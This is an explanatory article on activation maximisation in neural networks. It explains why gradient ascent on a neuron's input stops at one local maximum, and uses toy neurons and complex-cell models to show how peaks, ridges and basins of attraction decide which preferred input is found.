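# Why a gradient search for a neuron's preferred input stops at one local maximum, and how others are found

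## How a neuron's preferred input is found by optimisation

Activation maximisation is a method for studying what a single neuron in an artificial neural network responds to. A researcher starts from a random input, usually an image of random pixels, and changes it in many small steps that each raise the neuron's output. Researchers take the final input as an example of what the neuron prefers. When the input is an image, the method is also called feature visualization. Researchers first applied it to small image networks in 2009, and by 2026 they were also using it on image generators and on models that predict human brain activity.

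The idea has a forerunner in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its primary visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly when a bar of light appeared at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such a picture the cell's preferred stimulus. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune place the method in this tradition in their 2019 survey of it, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The search is easier in an artificial network in one respect, because anyone who has the network's weights can calculate which small change to a picture will raise a neuron's output, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had to try pictures one after another.

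### The neuron as a function of its input

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons in the first layer receive the network's input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and neurons in later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so each neuron's output depends only on the network's input.

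That output is the neuron's activation, written $a(x)$, where $x$ is the list of all the numbers in the input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 entries. We can think of the activation as a height above each possible input. Together these heights form an activation landscape, which for such an image has 150,528 horizontal directions instead of the two in a physical landscape.

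The same definition covers units other than single neurons, such as a channel (all the neurons that apply one filter at different places in the image), the output for a class such as "ladybug", or a sparse autoencoder latent. A latent is a direction in the network's internal activity that an auxiliary network has learned so that it tends to represent one concept. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing image classifiers, maximises these latents as earlier work maximised neurons.

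It matters which number one maximises. For class outputs, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) maximises the raw score rather than the probability that the network computes from it in its last step. The probabilities of all classes add up to one, so the probability of "ladybug" can rise only because the scores of other classes have fallen.

### The ascent

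The gradient of the activation with respect to the input is a list with one number for each entry of $x$: the rate at which the activation would change if that entry alone went up a little. Taken together, these numbers give the direction in which the activation rises fastest. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, yields the whole list in one backward pass through the network. In training, the data stay put and the weights change. Here the weights stay put and the input changes. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, each step is

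$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $x_0$ is the random starting input and $\epsilon$ is a step size that the researcher sets by trial. The loop computes the gradient at the current input, adds a small multiple of it, and repeats, until the activation has reached a chosen level or a chosen number of steps has passed. This is gradient ascent.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and posed the problem with a condition attached:

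$$x^* = \underset{x \;:\; \|x\| = \rho}{\arg\max} \; h_{ij}(\theta, x).$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, which in this case means the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, before the non-linear function. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases. The norm $\|x\|$ is the length of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it must equal a fixed number $\rho$.

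Their networks were small and were trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) or patches of natural images (12 by 12). They started with an image whose pixels were each drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then repeatedly took a step along the gradient and rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset's images, until the activation no longer increased by much.

A neuron with two inputs illustrates the loop. Let its activation be $3x_1 + 4x_2$, so that the gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere, and let the input's norm be fixed at 1. At the starting input $(1, 0)$ the activation is 3. A step of size 0.1 leads to $(1.3, 0.4)$, which is rescaled to about $(0.96, 0.29)$, where the activation is 4.04. After a second step it is 4.56. Further steps turn the input towards $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is proportional to the weights and gives the maximum activation of 5. For every first-layer neuron,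 as Erhan and colleagues point out, the best input is proportional to the neuron's weights and can be found without a search, but deeper neurons have no such formula.

### Why the input needs a bound

Without a limit on the input the problem may have no solution at all. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, proved the property behind this for ReLU networks without biases. Suppose every pixel value doubles. Each weighted sum in the first layer then doubles. A ReLU passes on twice as much where the sum was positive, and still zero where it was negative. Pooling layers, which take the maximum or the average over neighbouring positions, preserve the doubling too. The second layer therefore receives exactly twice its former input, and so on up to the neuron in question. For any positive number $s$,

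$$a(sx) = s\,a(x).$$

If an input excites the neuron, the same input at a thousand times the contrast excites it a thousand times as strongly. Activation therefore has no maximum, and gradient ascent could continue forever, partly by raising the contrast.

The property holds in measurements. When Geng and colleagues multiplied test photographs by factors as small as 0.0001, a bias-free version of the image classifier ResNet-50 kept its accuracy of 73.82% at every factor, while the ordinary version fell from 75.37% to 0.10%.

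Biases break the exact proportion, as does batch normalisation, a layer that recentres and rescales activations. But biases alone do not restore a maximum. The output of a ReLU network with biases changes at a constant rate far enough out along any straight line from the origin, so if it keeps rising along even one such line, it has no maximum.

So researchers impose a limit in different ways. *SALVE* subtracts a penalty that grows with the squared norm of the image. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, pass the image through a function that squeezes every pixel value into the range 0 to 1. Erhan and colleagues also tried keeping pixels in that range, on the digits, and got worse results than when they limited only the norm.

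A neuron's preferred input is therefore the one that activates it most among the inputs the experimenter chose to allow. In a ReLU network without biases, increasing the norm $\rho$ only raises the contrast of the best picture, but with biases it can also change the picture in other ways.

### Local and global maxima

A local maximum, or peak, is an input at which no small permitted change can raise the neuron's activation. The global maximum is the permitted input with the highest activation. Gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current input, so it can detect that it has reached a peak but cannot compare that peak with others.

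A function of one variable shows the difference. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook D2L, uses $x\cos(\pi x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 2, a curve with two valleys, and notes that flipping the sign turns minimisation into maximisation. The flipped function, $a(x) = -x\cos(\pi x)$, can stand for the activation of a neuron with a single input. It has a low peak of height 0.18 near $x = -0.27$ and a high peak of height 1.05 near $x = 1.09$, with a valley between them near $x = 0.27$. An ascent with small steps that starts to the left of the valley climbs the low peak and stays there, because every small move away from it lowers the activation. About 42% of starting points spread evenly over the range lead to the low peak, where the activation is roughly a sixth of its value at the high peak.

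Erhan and colleagues call activation maximisation a non-convex problem "in general". The term comes from minimisation, where a convex function is shaped like a bowl and any local minimum is the lowest point overall. The equivalent shape for maximisation is a dome, on which any peak is the highest. The activation of a neuron several layers deep need not be dome-shaped, so a peak found by gradient search is not guaranteed to be the highest. A non-convex function may still have a single peak, though, and in those small networks of 2009, most of the nine random starts per unit led to roughly the same pattern.

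### Noise, and how researchers suppress it

On images, gradient ascent with no further restrictions tends to produce a picture that people can't interpret. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to people it looked like high-frequency noise, in which colour and brightness jump from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got such noise in *Feature Visualization* even when they carefully tuned the step size.

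The gradient is probably part of the explanation. Many image networks shrink the image by applying filters only at every second position or by pooling. When the gradient passes backward through these layers, they spread it unevenly over the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, and each step of the ascent adds a little of that pattern to the picture. Zhu and Cangelosi add that networks are sensitive to small high-frequency changes in general. The same sensitivity underlies adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that still alter a network's answer. Olah and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why the patterns form.

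The search can still collapse into noise. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) ran it on units of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and in their calibration tests every run that did not start from a plausible image failed this way.

It would be wrong to see these pictures as failures to climb. For one raw channel whose usual activation lay between 3 and 5, Szokalski and Modrzejewski reached 14.3 with a jumble of fur and animal parts. The search had done what they asked of it, but the answer was of little use to a reader. The usual cure is a regulariser, a penalty or constraint $R$ that keeps the input close to natural ones, so that the search maximises

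$$a(x) - R(x).$$

Three kinds are common:

- Frequency penalties lower the score of an image in proportion to the differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image a little at every step.
- Random jitter shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that excite the unit even when they move.
- With an image generator as a prior, the search varies the input code of a second network that produces realistic pictures, so that every candidate already looks like a photograph.

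A related technique, preconditioning, rescales the gradient and leaves the objective alone.

All three regularisers have drawbacks. Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. A generator makes the most convincing pictures, but it is hard to know which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator. Bladon and Bent avoided using a generator for this reason. They searched for images that would excite the fusiform face area, a region that responds mainly to faces, as simulated by TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain responses. A face would have proved little if it had come from a generator that is good at faces. Their searches produced eyes, noses and jaws without one, and the best image had a predicted activation of 0.339, against 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Allowing colour as well as grey raised the activation only slightly, to 0.343, and brought back high-frequency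 texture.

### Dataset examples

A simpler way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of real inputs through the network and keep those with the highest activation. These inputs are called dataset examples, and their great advantage is that they are natural. Erhan and colleagues considered this method first and saw two difficulties: how to decide how many examples to keep, and how to tell what they have in common. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, as in a case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, it may be responding to the bird or to the branch.

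The main argument for optimising as well is that it separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. Photographs of baseballs contain stitching, but also grass, gloves and a round white object. An ascent starts from random noise, which contains none of these, and adds only what raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* sets photographs beside optimised images for several neurons and captions the pairs "Baseball—or stripes?", "Animal faces—or snouts?" and "Clouds—or fluffiness?".

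Recent work on sparse autoencoder latents supports the worry about photographs. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of latents with nearly identical top images, where one latent represented the presence of a pattern and the other its density. They then showed a language model the top images for a latent and asked which of two new photographs would activate that latent more. On bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Also showing it images with low activation raised its accuracy to 73.0%.

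Optimised images can sometimes show what a latent responds to when its dataset examples don't make this clear. Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied one latent whose dataset examples had no object or texture in common. Its optimised images all showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, which made it easy to see that the examples shared a diagonal layout.

It is doubtful that people generally learn more about causes from optimised images than from dataset examples. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 online participants and two experts. Each saw two copies of a photograph with a different patch covered, and had to say which copy excited a unit more. They were right 68% of the time when guided by optimised images of the unit's preferences, 66 to 67% with dataset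 examples and other alternatives, and 60% with no guide. An earlier study by the same group, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), found photographs more informative than optimised images. The argument from causes correctly describes how an ascent builds its image, but a viewer still has to interpret that image.

A finite collection may hold no input that excites the neuron strongly, while an ascent may leave the range of natural images altogether. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) centres on this trade-off. Researchers often look at the results of both methods. But a collection offers many different inputs at many levels of activation, while an ascent, as Olah and colleagues observe, generally gives "just one extremely positive example". This raises the questions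 of what determines which input the ascent finds, and which other inputs, perhaps just as exciting to the neuron, it leaves out.

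## When an activation landscape has one peak, several peaks or a ridge

A gradient ascent that stops at one input may have found the only peak, or it may have missed a second peak or a ring of inputs that excite the neuron just as much, depending on the shape of the neuron's activation landscape. Nobody can map that landscape over 150,528 dimensions. But we can work out its shape by hand for a neuron that responds to only one or two patterns, and these simple cases include landscapes with one peak, two peaks and a ring.

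### Peaks, saddles, plateaus and ridges

Suppose that every permitted input has norm 1. The permitted inputs then form a sphere, and a small permitted change is a short move along its surface. The gradient usually points partly out of the sphere. Subtracting that part leaves the slope that an ascent can use:

$$s(x) = \nabla a(x) - \big(x \cdot \nabla a(x)\big)\,x.$$

The dot in $x \cdot y$ means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. An input is stationary if $s(x) = 0$. Wherever the activation is smooth, a local maximum has to be stationary, but other inputs can be stationary too, so the terms need some care:

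- A peak, or local maximum, is strict if every small permitted change lowers the activation.
- A saddle is a stationary input from which some small changes raise the activation and others lower it, like the top of a mountain pass.
- A plateau is a region where the activation is the same in all directions. An input inside it meets the definition of a peak, even if the activation there is zero, but it is not a strict peak.
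- A ridge is a connected set of different inputs along which the activation stays high while it falls away to the sides. If the ridge is perfectly level, every input on it is a peak and none is strict.

Whether a ridge joins two peaks depends on how high the path between them must stay. Imagine that water covers every input whose activation is below some height $h$. Two peaks stand on the same island if a path between them never drops below $h$. They may share an island at 60% of the maximum activation but not at 90%. As the water falls, a new island appears at each peak, and islands merge at saddles. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) uses Morse theory, the mathematics behind this picture, to study neurons in monkeys and in image networks. It follows the level set, which is the set of all images with a given activation, as the height changes.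 If the level set's number of pieces changes between two heights, there must be a critical point, such as a peak or saddle, between them.

### Two patterns, one peak or two

Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular patterns of norm 1, so $u \cdot v = 0$. For example, $u$ could be a bar in the left half of an image and $v$ a bar in the right half, each on a background of zeros. The number $u \cdot x$ measures how much of $u$ the input $x$ contains. An input of norm 1 made only of these two patterns has the form $x = \cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v$, where $\theta$ is its angle from $u$. Because the norm is fixed, anything else in the image leaves less for $u$ and $v$.

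The simplest neuron is linear:

$$a(x) = u \cdot x.$$

The activation $u \cdot x$ has gradient $u$ everywhere, so its slope along the sphere is $u - (u \cdot x)\,x$, which is zero only at $u$ and $-u$. The activation is 1 at $u$ and −1 at $-u$, so the landscape has one strict peak, at $u$. Gradient ascent with small steps moves the input towards $u$ from any starting point except $-u$.

Now let the neuron respond to either pattern:

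$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x).$$

The only strict peak is $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal blend of the two patterns, with height $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Between the patterns, the activation is $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle from $u$ towards $v$. It rises until 45 degrees and then falls. The pure pattern $u$ has activation 1 and is not a peak, because turning the input towards $v$ by a small $\theta$ (in radians) loses about $\theta^2/2$ of the response to $u$ but gains about $\theta$ from $v$, which is far larger. Where the input contains negative amounts of both patterns, both ReLUs output zero, so a quarter of the sphere is a plateau.

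Gradient ascent can still stop at $u$. If the starting input contains a positive amount of $u$ and a negative amount of $v$, the second ReLU outputs zero and contributes nothing to the gradient. The ascent then turns the input towards $u$ and stops there, even though adding a little of $v$ would increase the activation. A random disturbance that did so would restart the ascent. Without one, a quarter of all starting inputs lead to $u$, a quarter to $v$ and a quarter to the blend, while the remaining quarter never leave the plateau. Finding three different end points therefore doesn't prove that the landscape has three peaks.

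The blend may help to explain a familiar fault in optimised pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied class outputs such as "grocery store", which must respond to rows of fruit as well as to a shop front. They call these different kinds of input the neuron's facets. Facets can also differ in colour, viewpoint or the number of objects, as with one red pepper and several green ones. The paper reports that earlier methods mixed facets inappropriately, and its authors suspected that different areas of the picture were developing towards different facets. But such a mixture can be the input that excites a neuron most, as in the example above, so it isn't necessarily a failure of the search.

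Two separate peaks do appear if we cube the responses and give $v$ slightly less weight:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x)^3 + 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x)^3.$$

Between the patterns the activation is $\cos^3\theta + 0.8\sin^3\theta$, and its derivative is

$$3 \sin\theta \cos\theta \,(0.8 \sin\theta - \cos\theta).$$

The derivative is zero at 0 degrees, 90 degrees and 51 degrees, where $\tan\theta = 1/0.8$. It is negative before 51 degrees and positive after, so the activation falls from 1 at $u$ to 0.62, then rises to 0.8 at $v$. Adding any third pattern to the input lowers both terms, so $u$ and $v$ are strict peaks on the whole sphere. The point at 51 degrees is a saddle, because moving towards $u$ or $v$ raises the activation and moving towards a third pattern lowers it. It lies on the border between starting inputs that lead to $u$ and those that lead to $v$. In the picture of falling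 water, one island appears at height 1 and another at 0.8, and they merge at 0.62.

The two neurons differ in how they respond when a little of another pattern is mixed in. Near $u$, the cubed response to $u$ falls by about $1.5\,\theta^2$, while the response to $v$ grows by a much smaller $0.8\,\theta^3$. A facet has its own peak only if the pure pattern excites the neuron more than the same pattern with a little of another mixed in. Raising each ReLU to a power $n$, with equal weights, shows how one case changes into the other. A pure pattern always gives 1, and an equal blend gives $2^{1-n/2}$, which is 1.41 for $n = 1$, exactly 1 for $n = 2$, and 0.71 for $n = 3$. With squares, $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ at every angle between $u$ and $v$, so a level ridge connects the two patterns.

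The same rule holds for more than two patterns. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012), a paper on statistical estimation, contains a theorem about sums of the form $\sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^3$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ are positive and the patterns $v_i$ are perpendicular. The strict peaks are exactly the pure patterns, however unequal the weights. Mixing any group of them in proportion to $1/\lambda_i$ also gives a stationary input, which for $u$ and $v$ is the saddle at 51 degrees. Ten patterns therefore give 1,023 stationary inputs, only ten of which are peaks. If the terms are squared instead of cubed, only patterns with the largest weight are local maxima. Such a neuron could respond almost equally well to ten patterns, yet every successful ascent would end at the same one or its negative.

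### Peaks in a network made of ReLUs

An ordinary ReLU network does not cube anything. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes such a network as a piecewise affine function, which means that its input space divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region the activation is

$$a(x) = w \cdot x + c$$

for a fixed list of numbers $w$ and a constant $c$. Each region corresponds to one pattern of ReLUs that are on (positive) or off, as *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) explains. The values of $w$ and $c$ change only where some ReLU switches.

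If nothing limits the input, no strict peak can lie inside a region, because a small step in the direction of $w$ raises the activation unless $w$ is zero, in which case the region is a plateau. Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden (2022) proved more generally, in *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions*, that no critical point lies in the interior of a region, or of a face or edge that regions share, unless the activation is constant there. Strict peaks are therefore possible only at corners. For example, with one input, the function $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $-|x|$, which peaks at the kink at zero.

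Plateaus are common in these networks, at least before training. If the first hidden layer has no more neurons than inputs, then for almost any choice of weights the input space contains a region where that whole layer is off and the output is constant. The gradient in such a region is zero, so an ascent that starts there never moves.

Fixing the input's norm at $\rho$ changes the result, because the permitted inputs then form a sphere. On this curved surface, the function $w \cdot x + c$ has exactly one strict peak, at $\rho w / \|w\|$. If this input lies inside the region where the formula holds, it is also a strict peak of the neuron's activation. Each linear region can therefore have at most one strict peak in its interior, though other peaks may lie on the borders. If the experimenter instead limits each pixel to values between 0 and 1, the activation within a region keeps rising until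 the input reaches the region's border or pixels reach the ends of their range.

Biases are enough to give two facets separate peaks. Let each ReLU respond only when its pattern exceeds a threshold $b$:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x - b).$$

With $b = 0.8$, the equal blend contains only 0.71 of each pattern, so it doesn't excite the neuron. The landscape has two strict peaks of height 0.2, at $u$ and $v$, with a plateau at zero between them. With $b = 0.3$, the same two facets produce three peaks. Near $u$ only the first ReLU is on, so $w = u$, and $u$ is a peak of height 0.7. By symmetry, $v$ is also a peak of height 0.7. In the middle both ReLUs are on, so $w = u + v$, and the blend is the highest peak, at 0.81. The activation dips to 0.65 between each pure pattern and the blend.

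### Complex cells and the ridge

The best inputs for a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex, form a ring. Hubel and Wiesel distinguished these cells from simple cells in the cat's primary visual cortex. Simple cells prefer a bar at one position, while complex cells are less sensitive to position. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes the difference with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bands. The phase of a grating is the position of its bands within one cycle. A simple cell responds only if orientation and phase are right, while a complex cell needs the right orientation but responds strongly over a wide range of phases. Changing the phase moves the bands sideways, so invariance to phase is also invariance to small shifts in position, as *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* points out.

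The standard description of a complex cell is the energy model:

$$a(x) = (g_1 \cdot x)^2 + (g_2 \cdot x)^2.$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are Gabor patterns, small gratings that fade out towards their edges, with the same orientation and band width but a quarter of a cycle apart in phase. If they are perpendicular and have norm 1, the two terms add up to 1 for every input of the form $\cos\varphi\, g_1 + \sin\varphi\, g_2$, and to less for every other input on the sphere. As $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 360 degrees, this formula gives, to a good approximation, the same Gabor pattern at every phase. The landscape therefore has a full circle of equal maxima and no strict peak. An ascent ends at the phase present in its starting noise, so repeated runs from different noise would end at points all around the circle.

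This depends on the two weights being exactly equal. Reduce the second to 0.9, and the activation on the circle becomes

$$\cos^2\varphi + 0.9 \sin^2\varphi = 1 - 0.1 \sin^2\varphi.$$

Now only $g_1$ and $-g_1$ are peaks, and $g_2$ and $-g_2$, halfway between them, are saddles. The response is still at least 0.9 everywhere on the circle. This tiny change in the neuron has hardly changed its response to any picture, but it has reduced the number of maxima from infinitely many to two.

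In *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) showed that, in general, a neuron whose activation contains squares and products of the input's entries strictly speaking has no invariance at its best input. The activation falls in every direction unless the two largest weights are equal and there is no linear term. They therefore look for the directions in which the activation curves downwards least. At $g_1$, with weights 1 and 0.9, the second derivative is −0.2 along the circle and −2 in directions perpendicular to both patterns, so the peak is ten times as sharply curved across the ridge as along it.

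The same measurement works on neurons that nobody designed to be invariant. Berkes and Wiskott trained model neurons to make their outputs vary as slowly as possible on sequences from a small window moving over natural images. One neuron's preferred input was a Gabor pattern, and its activation stayed at 99.6% of the maximum when the pattern's phase shifted by a quarter of a cycle. When they moved along the sphere from the same input in a direction that changed the pattern's orientation, the activation fell below 80% of the maximum after 55 degrees of travel.

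Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a different mechanism, in which a complex cell adds up the outputs of several simple cells that prefer different phases. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) compared this model with the energy model. Because real connections are unlikely to all have the same strength, the researchers let the weights and preferred phases vary a little. The model cell then had a single best phase, but its activation stayed above 80% of the maximum at every phase.

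In a version with four simple cells, the pair of opposite peaks can become one. Squaring alone gives the same response to a picture and its negative, but applying a ReLU first allows the responses to differ. The cells prefer phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the model squares their ReLU outputs and adds them with weights 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95. Along the circle, the total steadily falls from 1 at phase 0 to 0.9 at phase 180 and then rises back to 1, so the ridge has one strict peak.

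The two mechanisms may describe the same biology. According to *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex*, the pair of filters in the energy model is probably a summary of a larger pool of filters with similar orientations and many phases. If so, the weights would all be exactly equal only by coincidence, and the landscape is more likely to be a ridge with slight bumps.

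Activation maximisation reveals less about a ridge with slight bumps than about a perfectly flat one. Cadena and colleagues ran six plain searches from white noise on their version of Hubel and Wiesel's complex cell, and four ended at the picture that excited the cell most. That picture is a single Gabor pattern, which the method also finds for a simple cell, so it doesn't show the complex cell's insensitivity to phase, the one property that distinguishes the two types. They recovered the other phases only by adding a term that rewarded differences among the six pictures.

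### Three different things to count

The number of peaks, the number of facets and the extent of a neuron's invariance are easy to confuse, because each can explain why several different pictures excite the same neuron. The toy neurons show that the three are only loosely connected.

| Neuron | Facets | Strict peaks | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u \cdot x$ | one | one | none |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x)$ | two | one, a blend | none |
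| the same with cubes, weights 1 and 0.8 | two | two | none; the activation drops to 0.62 |
| energy model, equal weights | one orientation at every phase | none | a level circle |
| energy model, weights 1 and 0.9 | one orientation at every phase | two | a circle at 0.9 or above |

Peaks are a mathematical property of the activation and the limits on the input, while facets depend partly on human judgement, because someone has to decide which pictures are of the same kind. The two peaks of the uneven energy model are the same grating with light and dark exchanged, and most people would call that one facet. *Feature Visualization* describes one neuron that responds to many kinds of ball, which is variety within one idea. It also describes a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to unrelated kinds of input, in this case the faces of cats and foxes as well as car bodies. These descriptions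 don't establish how many peaks either neuron has.

The shape of the landscape depends on how the network combines the facets. *Zoom In*, an online article on the connections inside image networks, reports that these networks quite consistently detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the two responses. If the neuron that combines them simply added the two, the image that activates it most might contain dogs facing both ways. If it responded more to one clear dog than to a mixture, each direction could have its own peak.

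A neuron can be invariant to many changes in its input without having a ridge. Berkes and Wiskott point out that, at almost any input that is not a peak, the activation stays constant along a surface with two dimensions fewer than the input space, or 150,526 dimensions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Most of these changes have no simple name, and they exist for the linear neuron $u \cdot x$ as much as for a complex cell. A ridge is much rarer, because it contains inputs that are very different from the best one but excite the neuron nearly as much.

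Wang and Ponce found an example of the common kind in a neuron in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Their search for its preferred image led to a round, reddish-pink object. On a two-dimensional map of images around that peak, those that produced 80% of the maximum response formed a closed loop, and along the loop the object passed through nearly the full circle of hues. The neuron still preferred reddish pink, though it also responded to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast. The loop does not show that the neuron was invariant to colour, because a loop of equal responses surrounds any isolated peak on such a map.

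## Why an ascent ends at the first strong peak it meets

A gradient ascent with small steps stops at the top of whichever peak it climbs, because the slope there is zero. It stops at a peak of height 0.8 just as it would at a peak of height 1.

A peak's basin of attraction is the set of starting inputs from which a given search ends at that peak. Physicists and chemists study basins in the energy of groups of atoms, where the search goes down to a minimum instead of up to a peak. Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) explain in *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms* that with infinitely small steps, only one path leads from each starting point, so basins can't overlap.

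The slope is also zero at a saddle, but an ascent hardly ever ends at one. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves this for smooth functions, provided that the start is random, the steps are small enough, and the function curves upward in at least one direction at every saddle. The proof doesn't cover the kinks and plateaus of ReLU networks. For example, an ascent on the neuron that adds two ReLUs can stop at a pure pattern that isn't a peak.

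### How an early lead grows

The neuron with two separate peaks shows how the start decides the result. Its activation is

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x)^3 + 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x)^3,$$

with a peak of height 1 at the pattern $u$ and a peak of height 0.8 at the pattern $v$. Write $p = u \cdot x$ and $q = v \cdot x$ for the amounts of the two patterns in the input. When both are positive, the gradient is

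$$3p^2\,u + 2.4q^2\,v.$$

The push towards each pattern grows with the square of the amount of that pattern already in the image, so an image with twice as much of $u$ is pushed towards $u$ four times as strongly.

Each step adds $\epsilon$ times this gradient and then rescales the input to norm 1. Rescaling divides $p$ and $q$ by the same number, so their ratio changes only through the gradient:

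$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{q} \cdot \frac{1 + 3\epsilon p}{1 + 2.4\epsilon q}.$$

The ratio rises if $3p$ is larger than $2.4q$, which means that $p$ is larger than $0.8q$. After the step $p/q$ is higher still, so the condition continues to hold and the ratio keeps rising. When both amounts are positive at the start, the ascent ends at $u$ exactly when

$$u \cdot x > 0.8\,(v \cdot x),$$

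and at $v$ when the inequality points the other way. For this neuron, the rule is the same at every step size.

A random image with 150,528 entries and norm 1 typically contains only about 0.0026 of any one pattern. Suppose a start contains 0.0026 of $u$ and 0.0030 of $v$. It is slightly nearer to $v$, but the ascent ends at $u$ because 0.8 times 0.0030 is 0.0024, which is less than 0.0026.

The early part of such an ascent is slow. While both patterns are faint, $p$ grows at a rate of about $3p^2$, which gives

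$$p(t) \approx \frac{p_0}{1 - 3p_0 t},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting amount and $t$ is the number of steps times their size. It takes about half of the whole climb for $p$ to double and about nine tenths for it to grow tenfold. Then it shoots up. In the example, the amount of $v$ also grows for a while but never exceeds 0.04, because $u$ soon takes up nearly all of the fixed norm. The finished picture contains almost nothing of the pattern that was slightly stronger at the start.

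The "first" peak therefore belongs to the pattern whose response starts to rise sharply earliest during the ascent, which is not necessarily the pattern nearest to the starting point.

### Basin size and height

How often does a random start lead to the higher peak? Only the angle $\theta$ between the start's $u$–$v$ part and $u$ matters, and for random noise every angle is equally likely. A quarter of all starts contain negative amounts of both patterns, so their gradient is zero and they never move. The other starts cover 270 degrees:

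- If $u \cdot x$ is positive and $v \cdot x$ negative, the ascent ends at $u$. This accounts for 90 degrees.
- If $u \cdot x$ is negative and $v \cdot x$ positive, it ends at $v$. This accounts for another 90.
- If both are positive, the border lies at 51.3 degrees from $u$, which gives 51.3 degrees to $u$ and 38.7 to $v$.

Of the starting points from which the search moves, $141.3/270$, or about 52%, therefore lead to the higher peak and 48% to the lower one, so the 25% difference in height has almost no effect on the size of the basin.

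A large advantage in height only modestly increases the share of starts that reach a peak, so how often a search reaches a peak is a poor guide to its height. If the peak at $v$ had height 0.5, the peak at $u$ would attract 57% of the moving starts. Lowering the peak at $v$ to 0.1 would raise that share to 65%. The share can't exceed two thirds, because a start with a negative amount of $u$ and a positive amount of $v$ always leads to $v$.

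### The rule for many patterns

The same rule holds for any number of perpendicular patterns. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* proves this for sums of the form $\sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^3$ and the tensor power method, which replaces the input at each step with the gradient at that input, rescaled to norm 1. Gradient ascent with rescaling approaches this method as the step size grows without limit.

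To predict the result, multiply the amount of each pattern in the starting input by the pattern's weight and ignore the sign:

$$|\lambda_i \, (v_i \cdot x_0)|.$$

The method ends at the pattern for which this number is largest. That pattern's advantage over the pattern with the second-largest number squares at every step, so an advantage of 1.1 to 1 becomes 1.21 to 1 after one step, 4.6 to 1 after four and 446 to 1 after six.

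When an amount is negative, small steps can lead to a different peak from the power method. Suppose that $u \cdot x$ is −0.9 and $v \cdot x$ is 0.1, and that the neuron cubes both without a ReLU. The power method jumps to the positive side of $u$ in one step, because the square of −0.9 is positive, and ends at $u$. With small steps, the amount of $u$ only rises towards zero, and the ascent ends at $v$. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation*, prove that negative amounts stay trapped near zero in this way for every odd power from three upwards.

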